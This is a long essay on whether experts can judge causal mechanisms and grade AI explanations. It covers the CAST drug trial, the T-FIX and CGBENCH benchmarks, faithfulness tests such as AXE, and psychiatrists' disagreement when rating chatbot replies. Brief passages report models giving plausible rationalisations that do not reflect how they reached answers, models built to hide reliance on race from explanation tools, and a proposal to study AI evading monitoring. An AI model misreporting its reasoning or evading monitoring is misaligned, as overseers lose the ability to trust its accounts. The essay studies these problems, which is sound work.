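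Morris and colleagues had each participant make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, with nine attributes per option, and then report how much weight each attribute had carried. The researchers also estimated the weights using whichever models best fitted that person's choices. The average correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films. Excluding the many people who had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, lowered the correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Paid observers who saw all of a person's choices described that person's weights less accurately, which suggests that the participants were not just inferring their weights from their own behaviour. The participants also did better than a sample of decision scientists had predicted, so these experts had been too pessimistic about a mechanism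 in their own field.

These participants were members of the public choosing what they liked, and every attribute was on the screen. The stocking study concerned an influence that nobody had pointed out. Both results could therefore apply to the same cardiologist. She might accurately report how she weighed a patient's age against his symptoms, yet not know that the order of the cases affected her. Even a perfect description of her weights would not show that they were right for diagnosis.

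### Mechanism beliefs in clinical trials

Medicine provides a harder test of beliefs about mechanisms, because doctors act on them and researchers can then measure what happens to the patients. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they had frequent extra heartbeats. A plausible explanation was that an extra beat at the wrong moment could set off a fatal rhythm. Cardiologists therefore expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives, and many doctors were already prescribing them.

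The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987, tested that conclusion. Its design favoured the theory. Patients first tried the drugs, and the investigators randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. About half of these then took the drug that had worked for them, and the others took a placebo. The original statistical plan was to test only for benefit.

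In 1989 the investigators stopped giving patients two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many of them were dying. Echt and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported the deaths over an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
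| Other heart problem | 17 | 5 |
| Not the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo. The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, until 1991. In its first two weeks of use, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

The cardiologists were right that extra beats predicted death and that the drugs suppressed these beats, but they wrongly inferred that suppressing them with these drugs would prevent the deaths. The drugs most likely provoked dangerous rhythms in damaged hearts, though the trial alone could not establish this. The trial also did not show that the extra beats were harmless. Two trials from 1997 found fewer deaths from abnormal rhythms among patients taking amiodarone, a drug that works differently, although neither found a clear reduction in total deaths.

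Researchers have since counted how often trials overturn accepted treatments. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) identified 363 articles in ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* that tested an established practice. The evidence contradicted the practice in 146 articles (40%), supported it in 138 (38%), and was inconclusive in 79. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals* (Herrera-Perez et al., 2019) covers more than 3,000 trials. The 396 reversals are about 13% of the total, a lower share partly because the total also includes trials of new treatments.

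Neither percentage measures the share of medical practice that is wrong, because researchers are more likely to test treatments they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. The counts also mix different kinds of error. Some practices rested on a theory about mechanism, others on studies that compared patients without randomising them. A treatment can also fail because the dose was wrong, even when the theory behind it was right.

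Defenders of mechanistic reasoning reply that it is most useful for deciding what to test, since researchers cannot run a trial of every chemical on every disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues (2012), in *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*, found that new treatments beat established ones only slightly more than half the time. This does not necessarily mean that researchers chose badly, because doctors are supposed to randomise patients only when they do not know which treatment is better. Even so, a new treatment with a good theory and promising early results can have little better than an even chance of being an improvement.

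Some kinds of evidence about mechanisms do improve the odds that a drug will succeed. Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, estimated that drug programmes were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics linked the drug's target to the disease. Inherited differences act as natural experiments, because some people are born with a more or less active version of the target. Researchers in these cases had already seen what happens when the supposed cause varies, so they were not relying only on a plausible explanation.

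### Experts' forecasts of experiments

Researchers can measure how well individual experts predict results by asking them about experiments whose outcomes they have not seen. BrainBench, a neuroscience test, shows two versions of a published study's abstract, the original and one with the same background and methods but a different result. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave the test to 171 neuroscientists, who picked the real result 63.4% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose to only 66.2% when they counted just the top fifth of responses by self-rated expertise on the topic. Language models of the time averaged 81.4%.

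The neuroscientists were more often right when they were more confident. But they may have gotten some answers right without predicting the result, because changing the result in a summary can leave small inconsistencies that a careful reader could spot.

Experts did worse on AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting past a model's safety training, and asked 25 experts which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained for the task and connected to a search tool scored 64.4%. The experts judged only a small share of the pairs. The sample was also narrow, since most ideas that fail badly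 never reach a conference, and experts may be better at telling a promising idea from a hopeless one.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared experts' ratings of research ideas before and after other researchers carried them out. In an earlier study, researchers had rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. In the new study, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea from one source or the other and wrote a short paper on it. Reviewers who did not know the ideas' sources then scored the papers. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the model's earlier lead disappeared. The first raters had evidently missed weaknesses that showed up in practice. The second scores were also opinions, but the reviewers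 had experimental results to base them on.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is only indirect evidence about the researchers' foresight, because a researcher can propose a losing method and still have judged its chances correctly.

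Other benchmarks use experts' opinions of research without checking them against any result. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 proposals from the hypothesis and experimental plan alone, with one researcher for each proposal. On average, 12 language models approved 64.8% of the proposals that the researchers had judged unsound. Ho and colleagues attribute these approvals to over-optimism in the models. In some cases the researcher could have been wrong instead, and nobody ran the experiments to check. Even a result would not always show whether the researcher was right, since a badly designed experiment can produce the result its author expected.

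### Turning a mechanism belief into a testable prediction

Nearly all of this evidence concerns experts' predictions, which test their beliefs about mechanisms only indirectly. A neuroscientist could pick the real result on BrainBench for the wrong reason, just as Newton gave a wrong reason for his correct answer. Another could understand the mechanism but misjudge the strength of its effect. To test the belief itself, a researcher would have to record why an expert expects a result, then change the supposed cause and see whether the result changes as the expert predicted.

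This requires a prediction about an intervention, which is different from a prediction about what usually goes together. In the notation of causal inference, "do" marks a condition that somebody has brought about. The cardiologists of the 1980s had good evidence that

P(death | few extra beats) < P(death | many extra beats)

They acted as if they also knew that

P(death | do(give a drug that suppresses extra beats)) < P(death | do(give a placebo))

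The first statement can be true when the second is false, and only an experiment like the trial could show that the second was false for these drugs.

Keil treats the ability to design successful interventions as a hallmark of causal understanding, but an intervention can succeed even when the explanation behind it is wrong. People who believed that bad air caused malaria drained marshes, and malaria declined because mosquitoes had lost their breeding grounds. To tell two explanations apart, a researcher needs an intervention for which they predict different results.

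Suppose the cardiologist blames the man's faint on too little blood passing the valve, while a colleague blames a reflex. Replacing the valve should stop the faints under either explanation. If she puts the chance of that at 90% and her colleague puts it at 85%, success multiplies the odds in favour of her explanation by only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. Curing the patient would therefore do very little to settle their disagreement.

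Beliefs about a model's reasoning can be much easier to test. The cardiologist might think the model took its diagnosis from the clinic's address, and say there is a 70% chance that its answer will change if an engineer removes the address. Her colleague thinks the model used the medical findings and says 5%. If the answer changes, the odds favouring the cardiologist's explanation over her colleague's rise by a factor of 14 (0.70/0.05). If it stays the same, they fall to about a third of what they were (0.30/0.95).

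Experts should write such predictions down before anyone runs the test. Heck recommends this practice, called preregistration, because it prevents people from adjusting an explanation to fit the result and then forgetting that they did. He also recommends checking that an intervention affects only the part of the process it should. For the model, this could mean substituting a different clinic's address, and separately changing the medical findings but not the address.

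A failed prediction shows that something in the expert's reasoning was wrong, but not which part. The cardiologist could be right that the model used the address but wrong to assume that nothing else in the letter gave the same information. Heck notes that a single study cannot separate a mistaken theory from a mistaken supporting assumption, so researchers have to vary the conditions and test again.

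With enough predictions of this kind, an evaluator could measure an expert's calibration on mechanisms in the same way as for diagnoses. For patients, the evidence would mostly have to come from trials of groups, because nobody can observe the same man climbing the same stairs both with and without the reflex. An expert could therefore have a good record on how a disease works in general and still be wrong about the patient whose case she is using to grade a model.

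## Grading a model's explanation by its agreement with experts

Researchers can compare a model's explanation with what experts in the field would say, which takes fewer resources than testing the explanation by experiment. Benchmarks that do this can score hundreds of explanations, but any mistakes the experts make about mechanisms carry over into the scores.

### How T-FIX scores an explanation

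*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You et al., 2025) is a benchmark of seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. It measures "expert alignment", meaning how far the claims in a model's explanation reflect the concepts, evidence and inferences that experts consider relevant. In one task, a model predicts from two hours of hospital records whether an emergency patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

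An earlier benchmark, FIX, handled explanations made of groups of input features, such as the pixels that form one cluster of galaxies. It gives each of the d features the average score of the groups that contain it (or 0 if there are none), then averages over features:

FIX score = (1/d) Σ (average expert alignment of the groups containing feature i)

Written explanations don't come divided into groups, and they can contain repetition or details that are not in the data, so T-FIX needs more steps.

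Experts first settle a list of criteria for the task. A language model (GPT-5-mini in the main experiments) does the rest. It splits the explanation into separate claims, merges repeats, and drops any claim that has no support in the record or does not help explain the prediction. About 23% of claims fail this filter. For each criterion, the model then gathers the related claims and marks the group as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). A claim that belongs to several groups keeps its best mark, and the final score is the average over all n claims:

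T-FIX score = (1/n) Σ aᵢ, where aᵢ is the highest mark among the groups containing claim i

Dropped claims stay in the count and score 0, as do claims that match no criterion.

Suppose the record of a 71-year-old woman shows a temperature of 38.9 °C, a heart rate of 112 and a blood lactate of 2.6 mmol/L. A model predicts sepsis. It explains that she is 71, an age at which infection is more dangerous, that she has a temperature of 38.9 °C and a heart rate of 112, that her lactate is raised, and that she looks distressed. Under the benchmark's sepsis criteria, a grader could reasonably give these marks:

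| Claim | Criterion | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| She is 71, which raises the danger | Age 65 or over | 1 |
| Her temperature is 38.9 °C | At least two signs of body-wide inflammation | 1 |
| Her heart rate is 112 | At least two signs of body-wide inflammation | 1 |
| Her lactate is raised | Lactate of 2 mmol/L or more | 0.5 |
| She looks distressed | None, because the record does not mention it | 0 |

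The score is 3.5/5, or 0.70. The lactate claim loses half a mark because it gives no figure. Temperature and heart rate earn full marks only as a group, because the inflammation criterion requires two signs. If the grader scored them separately, each would get half a mark and the overall score would fall to 0.50. Havaldar and colleagues added the grouping step after their experts raised this problem.

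However, the formula doesn't penalize omissions. If the model had written only the first claim, it would have scored a perfect 1.0, because T-FIX averages over only the claims an explanation makes.

The criteria also mix causes with signs that only predict. One of the nine sepsis criteria gives credit for noting that doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures within two hours. These orders are useful clues because they show that a doctor already suspects infection, and they help determine which patients the benchmark counts as high-risk. But ordering a blood culture does not cause sepsis, so an explanation can match the criterion without describing the mechanism.

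### Validation and results

To check the pipeline, annotators reviewed GPT-5-mini's work on 35 explanations. They rated it 94% accurate at splitting claims, 87% at filtering and grouping them, and 92% at scoring them, with half credit for borderline work. The annotators agreed well with each other on splitting (a kappa of 0.72) but less well on the other two steps (about 0.40). They were the paper's authors, doctoral students in machine learning trained by the experts, and they judged GPT-5-mini's decisions instead of scoring the explanations themselves. Experts also reviewed 10 to 20 scored examples per task and largely agreed with the scores, although the medical tasks first needed extra prompt changes.

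The scores depend on which model does the grading. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations of maps of cosmic matter averaged 0.77 when GPT-5-mini graded them and 0.47 when a Qwen model did, though the best and worst models were largely the same with either grader.

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models from 2025 with four prompt styles. Average scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.92 in cosmology and psychology, and from 0.22 to 0.77 in medicine. Models that did a task well did not reliably explain it as experts would. On the sepsis task with the plainest prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy (65%) but the lowest explanation score (0.36), while Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest accuracy (59%) but the highest explanation score (0.56).

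Those accuracies are too close together to rank the models, and guessing would get 50%, so the models showed little skill on this task for the explanation scores to track. Across all tasks, most correlations between accuracy and explanation score were small or statistically insignificant. With 100 examples per task, the test had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only about a 50% chance of detecting one of 0.2, so it could have missed a weak correlation.

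Models can also give expert-like explanations for wrong answers. When GPT-5-mini sorted astronomical objects into 14 classes, its explanations scored 0.89, but it classified only 19% of the objects correctly. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a model can score highly by justifying a wrong classification in an astronomer's terms.

### Who wrote the criteria

OpenAI's o3 model searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria for each task. Ten experts (five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology) then removed bad criteria, added missing ones and refined the lists over several rounds. They left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged.

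The draft may have been good, since most of the sepsis list consists of standard clinical scores and thresholds that an intensive care doctor would probably have written down anyway. But the figure could also reflect anchoring, the pull of a starting point on later judgments. A doctor who reads a sensible-looking list may accept many items she would never have thought to include, and may overlook a missing item because nothing on the page reminds her of it.

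The experts would keep most of the draft under either explanation, so the 90% figure doesn't favor one over the other. It does show that the experts did not accept everything. Some of the cardiac criteria include qualifications that read like a doctor's amendments, such as a remark that one rhythm disturbance is generally considered more benign than others of its type.

To measure anchoring, researchers would need a second group of experts who had not seen the draft. If that group's list shared only half its criteria with the first group's, the draft might have steered the first group. But two groups working without a draft would also differ somewhat, and the researchers would need to know by how much. A simpler check would be to plant a few false criteria in the draft, such as a wrong lactate threshold, and count how many the experts remove. This would test whether they catch errors, but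 not whether they notice omissions.

Anchoring is a particular concern because a language model wrote the draft and the benchmark grades language models. If the models share a mistaken textbook account and the experts don't correct it, a model that repeats the mistake will appear to agree with experts. The risk is greater when no expert reviews the list, and the instructions for extending T-FIX to a new field make that review optional. A score from an unreviewed list would measure how well one model's explanations match another model's account of the literature.

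### Engineers' ratings and curators' explanations

Experts can also rate explanations directly. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) turns 118 industrial maintenance rules written by engineers into multiple-choice questions. For example, a rule might fire when a machine's temperature stays above 80 °F, and the model must pick what a technician should inspect. Five experts rated Mistral Large's reasoning on 27 questions, and 85% of the paired ratings agreed on a favourable verdict. Kappa was only 0.22 to 0.28, perhaps partly because nearly all the ratings were favourable, which makes agreement by chance likely.

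De Silva and colleagues then reversed the comparisons in the rules, so that "above 80 °F" became "below 80 °F" and the original action no longer followed from the rule. They also added "none of the above" as an option. All eight models chose it at most 24% of the time, and five kept the original answer on at least 48% of questions. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model on the normal questions, kept it 63% of the time. This suggests that the models often recognised the general form of a rule without working out whether its conditions supported the action.

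The 63% figure is for Claude, while the reasoning the experts approved came from Mistral, so the experts' approval and the models' failure do not show a contradiction within a single model. Keeping the old answer can also sometimes be reasonable. A stuck valve can make a machine too hot or too cold, so a technician might inspect it in both cases, although De Silva and colleagues did check the reversed questions by hand. The comparison does show, as the experts' ratings could not, that a model that merely recognises the rule can write the same explanation on the normal questions as a model that evaluates it.

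In clinical genetics, experts have already written explanations that researchers can compare with a model's. ClinGen, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, employs panels of curators who read papers and record what each shows about whether a genetic variant causes disease. *CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) gave models the same papers and asked them to classify the evidence and explain their classifications. A second language model judged whether the model and the curator had cited the same evidence and drawn the same conclusion from it. The curators wrote their explanations for ClinGen's own records, rather than by editing a draft made for the benchmark.

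Queen and colleagues compared explanations only where the model had classified the evidence correctly, and agreement still ranged from 49% to 70% for three models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o rose from 49% to 70% after seeing 30 examples of curators' work. Queen and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to match the curators' style, which would make the judge more likely to rate two explanations as similar. The judge also made errors, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed matches and false ones) of 0.74 against a manual review. Queen and colleagues describe the result as a measure of correspondence to human interpretation, not correctness, because the method does not allow for a valid alternative reading of a paper.

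### Agreement with experts and faithfulness to the model

An explanation can agree with experts and still be unfaithful to the model, or the reverse. The man who fainted on the stairs gives an example of each combination:

| | Describes what the model did | Does not describe what the model did |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts agree** | The model cites the narrow valve, and its diagnosis changes when an engineer edits the valve findings | The model cites the narrow valve but took the diagnosis from the clinic's address |
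| **Experts disagree** | The model says it relied on the clinic's address, and it did; or it relied on a true mechanism that experts reject, and says so | The model cites the man's new shoes but took the diagnosis from the clinic's address |

Expert grading separates the rows but not the columns, so it gives full marks to a convincing rationalisation (top right). *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that when a model produces plausible reasons, it shows only that it can produce them. The paper cites experiments in which people did the same, giving convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched.

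Rezaei and Krishnan (2026), in *From Residuals to Reasons*, deliberately produced rationalisations. In their system, language models study the cases that a simple statistical model predicts badly, then write a formula to correct the predictions and explain why it should work. One task was to predict how much protein a test-tube mixture would make. The system proposed that two ingredients, NAD and spermidine, strengthen each other's effect, which fits published biochemistry. Rezaei and Krishnan then scrambled the ingredient labels so that the names no longer matched the measurements, and the system gave an equally fluent biochemical explanation. The formula ran as written, but the biochemical explanation for it was a rationalisation.

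Two raters without expertise in the field flagged 80 of the 100 explanations that came from scrambled data, without knowing which ones those were. Language models acting as judges flagged 55 to 69. The usefulness of this result depends on how many sound explanations the same raters would flag. Explanations from scrambled labels may also be easier to spot than those that name the right finding for the right disease when the model did not use that finding. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites two studies from 2026 in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the predictions were wrong.

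Expert grading makes the opposite error when a model has found a true mechanism that experts do not yet accept. If cardiologists had written criteria in 1985 for explaining how to treat heart attack survivors, they would probably have included suppressing extra heartbeats. The claim that flecainide could itself set off fatal rhythms would have contradicted those criteria, and T-FIX gives such a claim 0, the same score as an invented observation. Most claims that contradict experts are probably wrong, so a low score is still evidence against an explanation, but nobody can count the exceptions until experts change their minds.

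### Tests that need no expert label

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object to any grading of explanations against a fixed answer. Two models can reach the same prediction using different parts of the input, so their explanations should differ, but a fixed answer favours the same explanation for both. Their example is image benchmarks that reward an explanation for highlighting the "correct" part of a picture, whether or not the model used it. The objection also applies to T-FIX if readers take its score as a measure of faithfulness, which Havaldar and colleagues treat as a separate quality.

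Rawal and colleagues propose a method called AXE for explanations that rank a model's inputs by importance. For each case, AXE takes the top few inputs in the ranking and finds the cases in the data that are most similar on those inputs alone. It then checks whether the model's predictions for these neighbours match its prediction for the original case. If the ranking is good, they should. The overall score is the share of cases in which the neighbours recover the model's prediction:

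AXE = (number of predictions recovered) / (number of cases)

In one example, a neural network predicted that a patient had diabetes, and four standard explanation methods disagreed about why. One counted body mass index in favour of diabetes and another counted it against. The explanations could be scored without a doctor saying which inputs should matter. Each score was the share of five neighbours with the same prediction, and the four explanations scored 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

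Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on models built to mislead explanation methods. These models based decisions about credit or crime on a protected attribute such as race or sex, but caused common explanation methods to name a harmless input instead. AXE scored the true explanation above the false ones in all ten comparisons. Two older measures, which alter an input and check whether the output changes, did worse: one failed in three of the ten comparisons and the other in seven. Rawal and colleagues attribute these failures to the altered inputs, which can be unlike any real case, so a model can behave differently on them. Editing a patient's referral letter carries the same risk if the result no longer resembles a real letter.

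AXE has a different weakness, because an input can predict a model's output without influencing it. If a model used only race, and postcode closely tracked race in the data, an explanation that named postcode would also score well. AXE works only on tables of data, not free text.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies a similar idea to written explanations. A second model tries to predict how the first will answer a related question, with and without the first model's explanation. If the explanation improves the prediction, it must contain some information about the first model's behaviour. Explanations helped for every model in the study, and a model's own explanations contained information that an outside observer could not supply. This is good evidence against dismissing such explanations. However, the result is an average, and an explanation that helps predict most answers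 can still omit the detail that decided a particular one, such as the clinic's address in this case.

When an explanation is about the world rather than the model, researchers can test the mechanism it describes. Rezaei and Krishnan hid a known formula in artificial data, and all eight corrections their system kept contained both hidden patterns and omitted the irrelevant variable. When they shuffled the protein yields at random, the NAD and spermidine interaction appeared in none of five runs, compared with four or five on the real data. The finished formulas improved predictions for new batches in 95% of comparisons when the batches followed the same protocol, but in under 3% when the protocol and ingredient ranges were different. Rival methods also did much worse on the second set, so the change in conditions explains part of the failure. Still, a biochemist should hesitate to treat the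 formulas as a general account of how the ingredients work.

### Why experts should still be able to check the reasoning

These tests don't show a doctor whether to act on a prediction. Havaldar and colleagues argue that professionals need reasoning they can verify against the principles of their field. In their example, two models correctly predict sepsis. The first model's explanation is based on the patient's age of 37 and visible distress, while the second's is based on a temperature of 102 °F, a fast heart rate and the standard inflammation criteria. A doctor can check the second explanation against the chart in a few seconds, but even a perfectly faithful account of the first model's calculations might be of no use to her.

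An explanation that a clinician can check may help her even if it is unfaithful to the model's reasoning. If the patient does have the fever and fast heart rate it cites, and together they justify treatment, she has a good reason to treat the patient whether or not the model used them. When deciding whether to treat, she can judge the explanation as she would any other argument.

That defence is weaker when the explanation is selective. A model could cite three true findings that suggest sepsis and leave out two that suggest something else. Every claim would match the chart, and the explanation could still get a perfect T-FIX score. The doctor would have to look for the missing findings herself, which would use up some of the time the explanation saved. Havaldar and colleagues suggest training models to give more expert-like explanations. That could make the reasoning easier to check, but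 it could also teach a model to write what experts expect without changing how it reaches its answers.

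## Disagreement among experts who rate AI outputs

The first cardiologist gave the explanation of the man's faint four out of five, but a second might give it two. Developers usually average such scores and treat the difference as noise, but they rarely check whether it is noise. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major papers on training from human feedback, most of which gave no figures for agreement between raters.

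### Measuring agreement on a scale

Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for chance, suits two raters who sort items into categories. It can be low even when raw agreement is high, if nearly all items fall into one category. Two doctors who each approve 90% of replies at random would match on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually match on 85%, kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.17. In its basic form, kappa also suits numerical ratings poorly, because it counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5.

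Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and can count large gaps more heavily than small ones:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement measures how much different raters' scores for the same reply differ. Expected disagreement measures how much scores differ when picked at random from the whole set, regardless of reply. Alpha is 1 if the raters always match, 0 if observed disagreement equals expected disagreement, and negative if observed disagreement is greater.

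A constant difference in strictness between raters can produce a negative alpha, even if the raters don't have opposite tastes. Suppose one psychiatrist gives each of ten replies a 4, and another gives each of them a 2. Their scores for the same reply always differ by two points, while two scores picked at random from all twenty differ only about half the time. With squared differences, alpha is −0.9, although neither psychiatrist rated any reply above another.

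The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies themselves. In the version Jafari and colleagues used, it is

ICC = V(replies) / (V(replies) + V(raters) + V(residual))

V(replies) is the variance due to differences between replies that the raters agree on. V(raters) is the variance due to differences in strictness, and V(residual) covers everything else, including slips and disagreements over particular replies. With an ICC of 0.2, only a fifth of the variation in individual scores reflects shared views of the replies. The ICC also depends on which replies are rated. If they are all about equally good, it will be low even when raters seldom differ by more than a point.

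### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues gave their three psychiatrists a better chance to agree than many graders get. Before the study began, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales, scoring practice examples and discussing where they differed. Each then worked alone through 360 replies, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, without knowing which model had written which. They scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, giving 8,640 scores.

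| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
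| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

By convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and researchers should not draw conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67. All the single-rater ICCs and alphas in the study are below these thresholds. The psychiatrists did not agree even on correctness, which Jafari and colleagues defined as conformity with clinical evidence.

Most of the disagreement on the boundaries factor, which concerns how clearly a reply states the model's limits, was about how strict to be. Psychiatrist A's scores averaged 3.8 and psychiatrist C's averaged 2.1. C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies and to 96% of the replies that A scored 4, so C's scores varied little with A's. The ICC is slightly above zero, which indicates a weak tendency to rank replies in the same order. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha to mean that when one rater scored high, the others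 systematically scored low, but their own counts suggest that a difference in strictness is a simpler explanation.

Jafari and colleagues report that psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm, although disagreement was marginally higher for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The mean absolute deviation (the average distance of scores from their mean) was 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm, and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the lowest of the ten risk types. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but it is weaker evidence if the researchers picked two categories from near the ends of the list after seeing the results. The pattern is still worrying because the psychiatrists disagreed most about several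 of the situations where a bad reply could do the most harm.

In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, each psychiatrist described a consistent approach. A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and usually passed it if it could not. B worried that a safe but cold reply would lead a person to close the chat and never seek help. C looked for attention to the user's culture and circumstances. C also gave a high boundaries score only if the reply included a reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional, because a model cannot know how isolated a user is or whom they could consult. A thought it was enough that a reply was not presented as therapy and suggested professional help.

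Nisbett and Wilson found that people often explain their judgments with plausible reasons that were not the real causes, and these interviews took place after the scoring. C's explanation does fit the scores, since C said very few replies contained the reminder and gave nearly all the replies a 2. A researcher could test this explanation further by checking whether C gave higher scores to the replies with the reminder.

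The evidence for a general difference in outlook is less clear. Jafari and colleagues say that C saw the replies as both less helpful and more dangerous, because C gave the highest scores on the two harm factors (4.73 and 4.78). But they also describe 5 as the best score on every factor. If that was true of the harm factors, C saw the replies as less dangerous than the other two raters did. The study also had only one psychiatrist for each approach, so it cannot separate the effect of an approach from the habits of the psychiatrist who holds it.

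Better measurement could resolve part of the disagreement about boundaries, although Jafari and colleagues conclude that it cannot resolve these disagreements. The evaluators could have asked separately whether a reply states that it comes from an AI and whether such a reply must say so. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed on the first question almost every time. They would still have disagreed on the second, which concerns the proper role of AI in mental health care.

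### What averaging can fix

If raters differ because of random slips, averaging their scores helps. When k raters score a reply, the part of their judgment they share adds up k times, so its variance grows by k². Independent errors partly cancel, so their variance grows only by k. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average is therefore

R = k²r / (k²r + k(1 − r)) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

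This is the Spearman–Brown formula. For a single-rater ICC of 0.2, it gives:

| Raters | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 0.90 |

So it takes 16 raters to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target. On the psychiatrists' figures, active listening would need 10 raters and boundaries would need 42, which is more psychiatrists than most projects could pay to read every reply.

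Even a reliability of 0.8 means only that a second panel of sixteen from the same profession would produce similar averages. Those averages could still be wrong if the experts share a mistake, and a larger panel would only reproduce that mistake more consistently.

The formula also assumes that the raters' differences are independent and random. A constant difference in strictness is not random, but if the raters see similar sets of replies, an analyst can easily correct it by subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores. This preserves the ranking of the replies but discards the information a developer needs to decide whether any of them is good enough to release, because A and C could rank them identically and still disagree about that.

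Averaging ratings does not resolve a dispute about standards. Suppose half of all psychiatrists share C's rule that a reply must identify itself as an AI, and the other half share A's more lenient view. The first half gives a warm reply without the reminder a 2, and the second half gives it a 4. Everyone gives a mediocre reply a 3. Both replies average 3, though no psychiatrist gave the warm one that score. A reward model trained on the averages would treat the two as equally good, even though half the profession finds the warm one unacceptable.

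The average also depends on who is on the panel. Twelve psychiatrists with C's standard and four with A's would give the warm reply an average of 2.5. With the numbers reversed, the average would be 3.5. The gap comes from different standards rather than rating errors, so adding raters would only give a more precise estimate of how common each standard is. A developer would still have to decide which one the model should meet.

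### How TASTE raised agreement

Disagreement about research proposals might be easier to reduce, because some of it concerns facts. Baig and colleagues tried to reduce it for TASTE, the benchmark that tests whether models can pick the AI safety proposal that experienced researchers prefer. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. One was to test whether an AI system that can observe side effects of its monitoring, such as delays, becomes better at evading the monitoring.

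Four researchers read the proposals for each question. Each scored every proposal alone, from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher), and marked their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

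| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Guessing would produce 50% agreement. The headline improvement, from 53% to 68%, compares all judgments before discussion with only the strong-confidence judgments after it. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement. Agreement among strong-confidence judgments rose from 59% to 68% after discussion, but with about 70 comparisons at each stage, a difference that size could easily be due to chance. Averaging the two partners' original scores produced no improvement (57%), which suggests that discussion did add something.

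For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They also compared proposals written for different questions, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores were tied on seven of the pairs and agreed with the labels 77% of the time on the other 85.

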